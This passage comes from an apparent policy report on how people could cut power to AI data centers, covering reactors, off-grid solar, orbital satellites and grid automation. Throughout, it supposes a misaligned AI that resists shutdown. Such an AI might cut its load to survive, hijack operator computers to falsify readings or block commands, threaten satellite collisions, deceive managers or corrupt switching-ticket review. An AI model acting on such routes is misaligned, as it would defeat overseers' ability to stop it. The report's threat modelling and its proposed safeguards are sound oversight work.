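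### Who could shut off a directly connected site

At a co-located site, the nuclear plant's staff can open the breaker on the line to the data center. They can also shut down the reactor manually, which drops the control rods in seconds. They usually work for a separate power company, and they are trained to shut down when they are unsure whether the reactor is safe. Control over the power therefore keeps some of the independence it loses when a data center's own managers run its gas generators.

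The federal government may also have more authority over a nuclear plant than over a gas plant. The NRC can suspend a license immediately when public health, safety or interest requires it, and it is legally required to protect "the common defense and security". That duty could cover a dangerous AI more easily than laws about electricity shortages do, although the NRC has used its powers for nuclear hazards and a company could challenge a broader use. Opening the data center's breaker and disabling its backup power would do less harm than shutting down the reactor, which would also take more than 1,000 megawatts from other customers.

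### Small reactors and microreactors

Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 megawatts each, and developers hope to build them largely in factories. Microreactors usually produce under 20 megawatts. Many small reactors would need new fuel about as often as large ones, but some designs would run much longer. Westinghouse's eVinci would produce 5 megawatts for at least eight years, after which the company would take the whole reactor away. Oklo has proposed a 75-megawatt reactor that would run for about ten years on one load of fuel.

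Most of these reactors are still designs. Russia has operated a floating plant with two 35-megawatt reactors since 2020, and China has a small gas-cooled plant in commercial service, but both have operators on site. In the United States, the NRC has approved a 77-megawatt design by NuScale, but nobody has built one yet. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) notes that only two reactors approved under the 1989 licensing process have reached commercial operation. Both are full-size reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

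Small reactors that connect to the grid also have to meet its technical standards. PJM dropped Oklo's planned 750-megawatt project in Virginia, which combined several technologies, from its current round of grid-connection studies. PJM said Oklo had never shown that the project could keep running through a sudden drop in voltage (Howland, 2026, *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle*). FERC rejected Oklo's complaint in September, and the company expected a delay of at least 18 months.

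A new NRC rule, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, and could let new reactors run with fewer people. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* lists smaller staffs and remote operation among the options. At plants that do not rely on human action to control an accident, operators could hold a general license instead of individual NRC licenses. The rule also lets manufacturers load fuel at the factory and ship the reactor ready to install, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

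Part 53 is optional and doesn't automatically remove anyone from an existing control room. A developer that wants fewer staff has to show that its design is safe without them, and Hogan Lovells expects the NRC to demand rigorous analysis (*NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). The NRC is also working on a separate framework for microreactors.

### Which jobs disappear

| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Work that disappears | Work that remains |
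|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor supplying a data center through the grid | Operating at Susquehanna; Crane due in 2027 | Frequent fuel deliveries | Plant operators, guards, mechanics, refueling crews and grid workers |
| Large reactor connected directly | 300 megawatts at Susquehanna, due to end in spring 2026 | Grid delivery to the data center | All the plant's jobs, and the grid work that supplies its safety systems |
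| Small reactor with on-site staff | Operating in Russia and China | Some emergency duties | Operators, guards, mechanics and usually refueling crews |
| Remotely operated microreactor | Designs | On-site operators and on-site refueling | Remote operators, security, mechanics, and factory and transport crews |

Developers often call small reactors "walk-away safe". They usually mean that if something goes wrong, the reactor shuts down and cools itself without pumps, outside power or human help. The full-size reactors at Vogtle already have a version of this passive safety and can cool themselves for 72 hours. But a reactor that has shut down produces no electricity, so passive safety doesn't keep an AI running. The AI would still need some way to fix the fault and restart the reactor.

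Faults could therefore stop a group of unattended microreactors long before the fuel ran out. Suppose an AI needs 100 megawatts and starts with 40 reactors of 5 megawatts each, twice as many as it needs. If each reactor averages one fault a year that only a person on site can fix, half will be out of action after about eight months. With one such fault every five years, that would take about three and a half years. Robots that could make the repairs would extend both periods.

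Remote operation could also weaken the deliberate cut-off. Operators in a distant control room could shut down the reactor quickly, but an AI that broke into their computers might send them false readings or block their commands. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the reactor to shut down whenever it loses contact with its operators and by giving local officials a manual shutdown control outside the data center's fence.

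## Could solar panels and batteries free AI from fuel?

An AI that ran entirely on solar panels and batteries would depend on neither a fuel supplier nor a utility, so outsiders would have to stop it at the site. Most commercial designs still keep a gas or diesel reserve for bad weather.

### How a solar microgrid works

A microgrid is a small power system that can run by itself. In an off-grid solar microgrid, inverters turn the panels' direct current into the alternating current that most data centers use. Without a public grid, the site needs grid-forming inverters to set the voltage and frequency. These are usually the battery inverters, since a battery can supply or absorb power at any moment. Control software charges the batteries, reduces the panels' output and starts the reserve generators as needed.

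In *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues simulated such sites hour by hour across the continental United States. In their solar designs, one large set of batteries replaces both the UPS and the diesel generators. A version that keeps the power as direct current all the way to the servers, and so needs no inverters, cost 17 percent less on average.

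### A constant 100 megawatts

Panels in a sunny place have a capacity factor of about 25 percent, which means that their average output over the year is a quarter of their maximum. An AI that draws 100 megawatts day and night therefore needs at least:

100 megawatts ÷ 0.25 = 400 megawatts of panels

In winter the panels may produce useful power for only 8 hours a day. The battery has to cover the other 16:

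100 megawatts × 16 hours = 1,600 megawatt-hours, or 1.6 gigawatt-hours

Batteries lose about a tenth of the energy that passes through them, which raises the panel capacity needed to about 430 megawatts. At the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues assume, the panels would cover about 1,800 acres, or 2.8 square miles. A 1-gigawatt campus would need 28 square miles, more than the land area of Manhattan.

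If the battery is full at sunset and the next two days are cloudy, with the panels producing a fifth of their usual output, the battery has to last 64 hours, until the sun returns on the third morning. The site uses 6,400 megawatt-hours in that time and the panels supply about 1,000, so the battery has to hold more than three times as much as it needs for a single night. The last column of the table assumes shipping-container batteries of 3.9 megawatt-hours each.

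| Weather | Time between full sun | Usable storage needed | Battery containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear winter night | 16 hours | 1.6 gigawatt-hours | 410 |
| Two days at a fifth of normal output | 64 hours | 5.4 gigawatt-hours | 1,400 |
| Two days with no output, such as under snow | 64 hours | 6.4 gigawatt-hours | 1,640 |

The site would also need more panels, because 430 megawatts of panels would produce only enough for each day's use and leave nothing to refill the battery. With 600 megawatts, the battery would refill in about four sunny days.

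The designs that Newkirk and colleagues simulated include one for southern California with 515 megawatts of solar panels and 1,536 megawatt-hours of batteries, for a maximum load of 99.6 megawatts. Its computers would use only about 68 megawatts on average, not counting cooling, so it has more spare capacity than it would if it ran at maximum load all the time.

### The 2024 study

In December 2024, Kyle Baranko and colleagues at Paces, Scale Microgrids and the payments company Stripe published a study of off-grid solar for data centers. According to *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025), the study was the first to popularize the idea.

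The researchers modeled thousands of combinations of solar panels, batteries and backup gas generators for data centers that could tolerate some interruptions. They summarized the results in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, published in North American Clean Energy. A system that got 44 percent of its energy from the sun cost almost the same as one that used only gas. At 90 percent solar, the electricity cost $23 more per megawatt-hour. The researchers thought developers could finish a well-planned project in 12 to 18 months, compared with at least three years for a new gas plant. They also thought the Southwest had room for over 1,200 gigawatts of data centers.

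Even the 90 percent design leaves outsiders some control over the fuel. Closing its gas valve would remove a tenth of its energy over a year, but the effect on a given day would depend on the weather. The AI might lose little or no power in a sunny week, but it could lose most of its power in a cloudy one.

### Prices and later estimates

Batteries became much cheaper after the study. The energy research group Ember put the average price of a battery system in 2024 at $165 per kilowatt-hour before installation, according to TaiyangNews' *Batteries Can Unlock '24/365 Solar Generation', Says Ember*. By late 2025, Ember put the cost per kilowatt-hour at $75 for equipment shipped from China and $50 for installation and connection, Balkan Green Energy News reported.

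Prices then rose in 2026. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that stationary battery packs averaged $89 per kilowatt-hour in BloombergNEF's annual survey, up 23 percent. Packs of all kinds cost $145 per kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* attributes the rise to trade disruptions and soaring demand for storage. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027.

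In the United States, a complete system costs more than these prices suggest. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) puts the cost of installed panels at $1,118 per kilowatt and installed batteries at the equivalent of about $210 per kilowatt-hour. For a 627-megawatt data center in West Texas, it estimates that solar would require 2,705 megawatts of panels and about 9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and that the electricity would cost $130 per megawatt-hour, compared with $61 from a gas plant. This probably overstates the cost of solar, because the analysis assumes that all the electricity passes through a battery and that a fifth of it is lost there. In practice, daytime power could go straight to the servers. The gas plant would also need backup, because it would be out of service about 33 days a year.

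Solar does better when estimates include the cost of waiting for power. In *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk and colleagues added the rental income that chips would lose during the wait and found that all-direct-current solar was the cheapest option in 70 to 89 percent of locations, depending on how long gas plants take to build. Without the lost income, electricity from these solar systems cost about $150 per megawatt-hour in the sunniest places and $1,100 on Washington's cloudy Olympic Peninsula.

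*Solar and batteries can power the world* (Brown, 2026) estimates that solar panels and batteries could meet 90 percent of a constant electricity demand in the places where 80 percent of the world's people live. The electricity would cost less than €80 per megawatt-hour, including a fuel backup, based on costs expected in 2030.

### The last few percent

Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) estimates that a site in Las Vegas could get 97 percent of a constant supply from solar and batteries for $104 per megawatt-hour. It would need 6 gigawatts of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries for each gigawatt of load. The same system would supply 99 percent in Muscat, Oman, but only 62 percent in Birmingham, England. Ember thinks reaching 100 percent would probably be uneconomical even in sunny places.

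Costs rise steeply as solar and batteries approach supplying all of the power. According to Volts, Las Vegas could get 60 percent of its power from them for $65 per megawatt-hour, but each additional megawatt-hour needed to reach 97 percent would cost about $167. The additional power costs more because the last batteries added are needed only for a few bad weeks a year and otherwise sit full, while the first ones are used every night. In the southern California design, the batteries are completely full more than a quarter of the time.

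An AI that can pause during cloudy weather needs fewer batteries. In the 100-megawatt example, preparing for two cloudy days takes an extra 3.8 gigawatt-hours of storage, which would cost $475 million at Ember's price and $800 million at S&P Global's. Spread over 20 years at 7 percent interest, that is $45 million to $75 million a year. If the site has about 100,000 chips, each worth $2.40 an hour (the rental price that Newkirk and colleagues use), shutting them all down for the 38 hours this storage would cover loses about $9 million. The extra batteries would pay for themselves only if such weather came at least five to eight times a year.

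Diesel is cheaper still for a company that doesn't want to pause. Generators for the whole site would cost $80 million at $800 per kilowatt, and covering the 38 hours would take about 266,000 gallons of fuel, less than some data centers already store.

Slowing down would work even better for an AI trying to do without outside fuel. On the cloudy days in the example, the panels still average a little over 20 megawatts. An AI that cut its load to 20 megawatts could run through weeks of such weather with the original 1.6-gigawatt-hour battery and no generators. This would leave four-fifths of its chips idle, which a commercial owner would be very reluctant to do, but an AI that only wanted to stay on might accept it.

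### What developers have built

The best-documented working example is a data center in Sparks, Nevada, which Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials opened in June 2025. Redwood built the power system in just under four months. Latitude Media described a 1-megawatt data center with 20 acres of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used electric car batteries. When full, the batteries can run the data center at full load for more than two and a half days.

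Crusoe (2026) reported that the power system was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, which implies about 40 hours of downtime. The company's computing service reached 99.9 percent availability by using the grid as backup. This is a good result, but the site is about a hundredth the size of the 100-megawatt example.

The planned expansion is weaker evidence about solar, because the larger site will have to get most of its energy from the grid unless the companies add a lot of equipment. Crusoe is adding 20 computing modules to the original four, for a total of 20 megawatts, but the power system can deliver only 12 megawatts. At 20 megawatts, the batteries would last about three hours, and 20 acres of panels probably average no more than 1 or 2 megawatts.

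Most larger off-grid projects are still only planned. In January 2026, the solar startup Exowatt launched a division to build off-grid sites in the Southwest, which would store energy as heat (Energy Central, *Sam Altman-backed Exowatt launches arm to power data centers with renewables*). Google is developing a campus with on-site batteries near Haskell, Texas (CoStar, *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers*, 2026), but batteries alone don't make a site independent of the grid.

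Crusoe has also agreed to buy 12 gigawatt-hours of iron-air batteries from Form Energy, according to ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator*. These batteries release energy by rusting iron and are meant for long discharges. Twelve gigawatt-hours would run a 100-megawatt site for five days. Storage on that scale could cover most cloudy spells, though not the difference between summer and winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) considers covering that difference with hydrogen, which a site could make from surplus summer power.

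### How long the equipment lasts

Solar equipment wears out slowly. Newkirk and colleagues assume that panels last 25 years and lose about 14 percent of their output in that time. They also assume that batteries are replaced after 13 years, but in their simulations the batteries have lost only about 11 percent of their capacity by then, so an AI could keep using them. Ember assumes a design life of 20 years for batteries, according to pv magazine's *Analysis finds "anytime electricity" from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025). Erthos, which sells solar systems, claims in Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* that its systems last 40 years, with new batteries about every 20.

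The electronics need attention sooner. The 430 megawatts of panels in the example need 860 inverters of 500 kilowatts each. If each inverter has a fault every five years that only a technician can fix, the site needs more than three repairs a week. Without repairs, about 18 percent of the panels would be out of action after a year. An AI that needed 100 megawatts would soon run short, but one that needed only 20 could run for about eight years before too few panels were working. This assumes that the faults are unrelated and that nothing shared by the whole site breaks, such as the main switchgear or the control system.

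Dust is a smaller problem because it reduces output gradually, rain washes much of it off, and robots already clean some desert solar farms. Many large arrays have motors that turn the panels to follow the sun. If a motor jams, its panels keep working at a fixed angle but produce somewhat less.

Heat and fire threaten the batteries more. Cells age about twice as fast for every 10 degrees Celsius of extra heat, so the battery containers need working cooling systems. In January 2025 a fire at Moss Landing, California, destroyed much of a 300-megawatt battery plant housed in one building. Newer plants usually keep the batteries in separate containers and use a chemistry that is less likely to catch fire. A fire might then destroy one container out of hundreds, but if it spread at a site without people, nobody would be there to fight it.

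Of the power sources AI companies use today, solar reduces AI's dependence on human upkeep the most. Without people, a gas plant might run out of fuel and stop within days, while a solar site could keep part of its load running for years. The AI would still need people or capable robots to maintain the servers and their cooling, and eventually to replace inverters and batteries.

### Stopping a solar-powered AI

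Deliberately cutting off the power is harder from a distance but still simple on site. Disconnecting the panels isn't enough, because a full 1.6-gigawatt-hour battery would run the AI for 16 hours at 100 megawatts, or for almost a week at 10 megawatts. A crew would instead need to open the breakers between the batteries and the servers, as at a site with a UPS, and lock them open.

Officials could easily find the site, because nearly three square miles of panels show up clearly in satellite images. It would also be difficult to defend, since a fence around the panels would be more than six miles long. But unless governments required a manual disconnect that local officials could reach, the data center's managers would control all of its power, as managers do at many sites with their own gas plants.

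Small solar systems are much harder to find. *We built a solar data center on a farm*, by benbyfax, who made the cost calculator for the 2024 study, describes running AI models on a single graphics card, usually with only six panels. In July 2026 the home solar company Sunrun announced a pilot that would spread computing across houses with panels and batteries (Martucci 2026, *Sunrun ‘distributed data center’ pilot taps its home solar and battery network*). At 1 kilowatt per house, 100 megawatts of computing would take 100,000 houses, which would look from the air like other houses with rooftop panels. No single crew could shut them all down, although each household could unplug its own machine.

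## Could data centers in orbit do without the grid?

In the right orbit, solar panels get sunlight almost all the time, so an AI data center there would need no grid, no fuel and few batteries. Outsiders could not cut its power, because no crew could reach a cable or a breaker. But it would depend on rockets to replace broken parts, and on radio or laser links to affect anything on Earth.

### How it would work

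Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night. A solar panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes, according to the study behind Google's Project Suncatcher, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025).

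To work together on a large model, chips on different satellites have to exchange data very quickly. Google's design needs about 10 terabits per second on each laser link, at least 100 times what commercial links between satellites provide. The satellites would fly close together, because the light reaching the receiver weakens with the square of the distance. The study's example cluster has 81 satellites and is 2 kilometers across, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 meters apart.

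### What has flown

Starcloud, an Nvidia-backed startup, put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. It used the chip to run Google's Gemma model and train a very small model on Shakespeare, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026). In May 2025, China launched 12 satellites that process data on board and exchange it by laser. The company Adaspace and its partners plan to expand the group to 2,800 satellites.

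Google's prototype satellite, built with the company Planet, launched on a SpaceX rocket on October 1, 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four of Google's TPU chips. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, it generates at most 1 kilowatt and can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes. In late October, engineers sent it a prompt from a ground station and got back a haiku.

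That is about a millionth of the power capacity of Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle campus. An AI that needed 100 megawatts would need 100,000 such satellites.

### What companies have announced

Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027. SpaceX revealed a much bigger satellite, AI1, in June 2026. It would supply 150 kilowatts of computing, measure 70 meters from tip to tip and cool its chips with a liquid radiator, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). The article describes a planned satellite, although its headline uses the word "launches". Griessel (2026) reported in October, in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, that SpaceX's orbital computing could begin by 2027.

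The largest proposals come from applications to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications from SpaceX for one million satellites, Starcloud for up to 88,000 and Blue Origin for 51,600. A million satellites like AI1 would supply 150 gigawatts, about eight times the average draw of the world's AI-focused data centers in 2025. But companies can apply for far more satellites than they will build, as they can with grid connections.

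### Panels and radiators for 1 gigawatt

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. If the panels turn 22 percent of it into electricity, the area they need is:

1,361 watts × 0.22 ≈ 300 watts per square meter

1 billion watts ÷ 300 ≈ 3.3 million square meters, or 3.3 square kilometers

Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat in the chips. Space has no air or water to carry the heat away, so the satellites have to radiate it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that each square meter of a surface radiates:

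heat = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. For a good radiator, with an emissivity of 0.9, at 350 kelvins (77 degrees Celsius):

0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 350⁴ ≈ 770 watts per square meter

1 billion watts ÷ 770 ≈ 1.3 million square meters, or 1.3 square kilometers

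A real system would need more panels and radiators. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked out a fuller design for 1 megawatt of computing (Turyshev 2026, in *Orbital Data Centers*). The design allows for aging panels, electrical losses, heat that the radiators absorb from the Sun and Earth, and a quarter more power for cooling, communications and control. Scaled up to 1 gigawatt, it would need 5.6 square kilometers of panels and 2.5 square kilometers of radiators, or about 3 square miles in total. A solar site on the ground would need about 28 square miles for the same load.

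The difficulty is getting the equipment into orbit. Turyshev estimates that it would have a mass of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, or 34,000 to 59,000 metric tons for a gigawatt. If each of SpaceX's Starship rockets carried 200 tons, that would take about 170 to 295 launches. Hotter radiators could be smaller and lighter. At 385 kelvins, an ideal radiator would need almost a third less area, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat.

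### Would anyone pay for it?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launch prices could fall from about $3,600 per kilogram to $200 by around 2035 if they keep dropping by a fifth each time the total mass launched doubles. Reaching $200 by then would take about 180 Starship launches a year. At that price, launching satellites like SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites would cost $810 a year for each kilowatt they generate. American data centers spend $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt on electricity.

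Turyshev is more skeptical, largely because his comparison also includes the cost of building the satellites. A data center on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting the chips. An orbital data center weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could match that only if building and launching it cost a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. A dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone currently costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Even if launch costs fell to $200 per kilogram, only $50 to $800 per kilogram would be left for building the satellites, far less than most satellites cost today.

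Supporters reply that SpaceX could launch its own satellites at cost rather than at the market price. The Google study estimates that cost at $60 per kilogram or less if SpaceX can reuse each Starship component ten times. Supporters also argue that satellites designed for AI could be much lighter. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of panels, each of which would collect sunlight, run chips and radiate their heat. Both arguments depend on hardware that nobody has yet operated at scale.

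Orbit also suits some kinds of computing better than others. Turyshev calculates that a laser link with a peak speed of 200 gigabits per second would average only about 26, because clouds and the horizon often block it. This favors jobs that need a lot of computing and little communication. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes stations of about 10 megawatts for inference only, because training needs faster links than orbit can currently provide. This limit offers little protection against a misaligned model that has already been trained, since running it requires only inference.

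### Radiation, broken chips and resupply

Google tested its chips' resistance to radiation by firing protons at them. It expects a well-shielded chip to absorb a radiation dose of about 750 rads over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, but even 15,000 rads caused no permanent failures. Turyshev estimates a five-year dose of about 5,000 rads behind thinner shielding in a similar orbit, so the memory could be a problem if designers cut shielding to save weight.

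Radiation can also corrupt a calculation without warning. Google estimates that this would spoil about one answer in 3 million, which is probably acceptable for inference, but the effect on training needs more study.

Ordinary breakdowns are a bigger problem. Technicians can replace a failed chip on the ground, but Google's simplest answer for orbit is to launch spares with the satellites. In a follow-up study, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) designed a system that robots could repair. Nobody has run such a system, so its failure rates are assumptions, including that 12 percent of the computing units fail each year. On those assumptions, it would need about 6.6 metric tons of new equipment a year for each megawatt, or 6,600 tons for a gigawatt, which would fill 33 Starships. About half of that is planned upgrades, which an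 AI that only wanted to survive could skip.

If all launches and repairs stopped, a 1-gigawatt system would lose half its computing capacity in three to five years and fall to 100 megawatts in 10 to 16 years. This assumes that 12 percent of the computing units fail each year and that another 2 to 10 percent are lost along with whole satellites. These figures overestimate how long the system would last, because they leave out thrusters running out of fuel and pumps wearing out. Still, an AI that needed only a tenth of the system might keep running for years after the last launch.

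Robots could extend that time only while they had parts. Turyshev's design keeps about six months of spare parts in orbit, and every new chip would still have to come from a factory on Earth. The robots are also unproven. Those on the International Space Station have replaced batteries and cameras, but people on the ground controlled them. Turyshev's system would need about 400 operations a year for every megawatt.

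### What people could still control

| Control | Who would use it | When the chips would stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker at a ground site, for comparison | A crew on site | At once | The crew has to get in and disable the backup power |
| Command to switch off the chips | The satellite operator | Seconds to a few hours | The AI may control the operator's computers or the satellites' software |
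| Timer that stops the chips if contact is lost | Nobody, once it is installed | Hours or days after the last valid signal | Builders have to include it before launch |
| Closing ground stations and relay links | Station owners and governments | They would keep running | The AI may find another link |
| Withdrawing the radio license | The FCC or a foreign regulator | They would keep running | It works only if the operator obeys |
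| Command to leave orbit | The satellite operator | Weeks to years | The satellite has to accept the command and have fuel |
| Refusing new launches | Launch companies and governments | Years | Another country may launch instead |

In orbit, the closest equivalent to a breaker is the command to switch off the chips. Sending it could be faster than sending a crew to a campus, and it would work on thousands of satellites at once. But nobody can padlock a satellite's power off, as a technician can with a breaker on the ground. If the AI had taken over the software that receives the command, people would have no manual switch to use instead.

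Turyshev's follow-up study recommends keeping customers' software fully separate from the system that controls each satellite's power and thrusters, which would have its own slow but independent command link. It also recommends requiring two people or two organizations to approve any order to cut power widely or leave orbit. The approval rule would make it harder for an attacker to destroy the system, but it would also prevent a single alarmed operator from shutting it down. The second approver would have to be reachable at any hour.

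A timer could switch off each satellite's chips unless the satellite regularly received a signed message from Earth, so shutdown would not depend on a command getting through. American rules already require satellites to have a reliable way to stop transmitting, such as a timer or a ground command, but a satellite that has stopped transmitting can still compute. Companies might resist a timer for the chips, because a fault on the ground could then shut down a working data center. The timer would also have to be separate from any software the AI could change.

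Launches and licenses, like grid connections, give people most of their control before the system starts running. Once the satellites are in orbit, withdrawing the license puts legal pressure on the company but doesn't disable the satellites. Radio licenses also generally don't cover laser links.

One company may also hold most of these controls. SpaceX owns xAI, launches most of the world's satellites and runs Starlink, which could relay data to and from an orbital data center. An AI that deceived SpaceX's managers could weaken several of the controls in the table at once, much as it could by deceiving the managers of a campus who run their own gas plant.

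If every command failed, a government could try to shoot the satellites down. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites of their own in tests. But a one-gigawatt data center made up of 100-kilowatt satellites would have 10,000 of them to destroy, and the debris would endanger everyone else's satellites.

### If the links to Earth were cut

An orbital AI could keep running after it lost contact with Earth, because its solar panels would still produce power and the satellites could still exchange data by laser. Turyshev's design also requires robots to be able to make repairs without constant contact with the ground. This is sensible engineering, but it means that some maintenance would continue without human approval.

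Cutting the links would still take away almost all of the AI's ability to act on Earth. It could no longer break into computers, move money or give people instructions. Copies on the ground would be unaffected, but if the AI existed only in orbit, then for as long as the links stayed cut, this could be nearly as good as cutting the power.

Keeping the links closed would be harder than closing them. Officials would have to shut down the operator's ground stations and persuade every other satellite network to refuse the AI's traffic. Even then, a collaborator could pick up its signals with an antenna small enough to hide on a roof. Jamming could block radio signals in one area but not worldwide.

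Cutting a large constellation's links to the ground would also make collisions more likely, because satellites avoid them partly by using tracking data from radars on the ground. A hostile AI that controlled the thrusters could cause collisions deliberately, or threaten to do so unless people restored its links.

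## How much of the power system does AI already run?

Power grids have run largely automatically for decades, mostly on simple equipment that follows fixed rules. Modern AI mainly gives operators better forecasts and advice. It controls equipment without a person's approval in only a few narrow jobs, but it increasingly determines what the people in the control room see.

### From sensors to operators

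Sensors at substations and power plants measure voltage, current and whether each breaker is open. A system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) sends these readings to a control room every few seconds and carries commands back, so an operator can open a breaker a hundred miles away.

A short circuit needs a faster response. Protective relays, small devices beside the equipment, compare the current and voltage with preset limits and can trip a breaker in about a tenth of a second. Nobody approves the trip, because the equipment could burn out before anyone read the alarm.

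Automatic generation control corrects smaller imbalances. Every few seconds, it calculates how far a region is from balancing its own supply and demand, a quantity called the area control error. Leaving out some minor corrections:

error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that reflects how much the region should help when the frequency drifts. Suppose B is −100, the region is exporting 50 megawatts less than scheduled, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60:

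−50 − 10 × (−100) × (−0.02) = −70 megawatts

The software then signals power plants to produce 70 megawatts more. Utilities have used versions of this method since the mid-twentieth century.

Dispatch software plans further ahead. About every five minutes, it searches for the cheapest combination of power plants that meets demand without overloading any line, even if a major line or plant suddenly fails. Human operators supervise all this. They also issue switching orders, approve maintenance, handle unusual faults and restart the grid after a blackout.

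| Task | Time available | Who or what decides | What newer AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | Relays with preset limits | Detection of some faults that relays miss |
| Correcting the frequency | Seconds | Automatic generation control | Little so far |
| Setting each plant's output | Minutes | Dispatch software under supervision | Better forecasts of demand and weather |
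| Switching lines and handling faults | Minutes to hours | Human operators, with some automatic switching | Alarm sorting and suggested plans |
| Approving maintenance | Days to months | Human reviewers | Automatic checks of each request |

Engineers are trying machine learning even in protection, the fastest of these tasks. A broken wire lying on dry ground may draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay. PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, by an engineers' committee on relays, lists using neural networks to find such faults as an emerging application.

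### Forecasting

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning on the grid. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning to predict conditions more accurately and also sees a role for it in giving operators real-time recommendations (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025).

A company that runs 10 gigawatts of hydroelectric, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River in Sichuan, China, launched an AI platform in July 2026 for forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and electricity trading. A manager told Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) that analyzing the water flowing into the reservoirs and planning operations used to take one to two hours and now takes about 10 minutes. The platform forecasts river flow up to 60 days ahead, but its average accuracy for days 11 to 60 is a little over 70 percent, according to *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026), a report in the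 Chinese newspaper 经济参考报.

Dispatch software and operators act on forecasts, so an AI that only makes forecasts can still affect the power supply. If it underestimated demand for the next evening, operators might leave too many plants switched off overnight and face an avoidable shortage.

### Advice to operators

Most of the new AI agents in control rooms give advice. The California grid operator has a system that reviews requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance. The operator receives more than 700 new requests a day for much of the western United States, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, the AI agents check more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, flag anything unusual and show the evidence. Human reviewers make the final decision. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*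 by Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the system, so they describe its speed better than its mistakes.

In the Chinese city of Hangzhou, an AI suggests how to reroute power when a substation risks overloading. A shift leader said his team uses these plans to issue orders and saves at least half an hour each time (张, 张 and 张, 2026, *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*). A similar agent has been on trial in Xiong'an, near Beijing, since February 2026. If several lines fail at once, it can propose a plan within a minute, where dispatchers might have needed hours. Each instruction must pass an automatic safety check, and a person must confirm it (李, 2026, *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*).

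Other tools sort alarms. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research group, has built one that identifies the most urgent alarms and answers questions in plain English (EPRI, 2026). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes another, at a US national laboratory, that runs on the control room's own computers.

Engineers have good reasons to let AI advise on running the grid but not control it. Khuhro reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that language models sometimes didn't follow instructions or made up types of grid data. Their agents therefore use conventional simulators and test a recommended action by rerunning the standard failure calculations.

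### Control without approval

The clearest example of AI doing more than advising is in Shenzhen, where by September 2026 a large AI model had worked in the grid's control room for a year. In 2026 it became part of the grid's "self-healing" system, which isolates a fault and restores power to customers through other lines. When this works on the city's 10-kilovolt network, power returns in 1.5 minutes on average, according to 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026). That leaves little time for anyone to approve each step. But many utilities had self-healing networks before modern AI, and the older versions follow rules that engineers can check in advance.

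The Shenzhen model also reviews switching tickets, the step-by-step instructions that crews follow when they connect or disconnect equipment. It takes less than 20 seconds to review a ticket, which used to take a dispatcher about 30 minutes. Deliberately disconnecting an AI's data center is also a switching operation, so if the reviewing software were compromised, it could reject the order as unsafe or change which breaker the crew opened.

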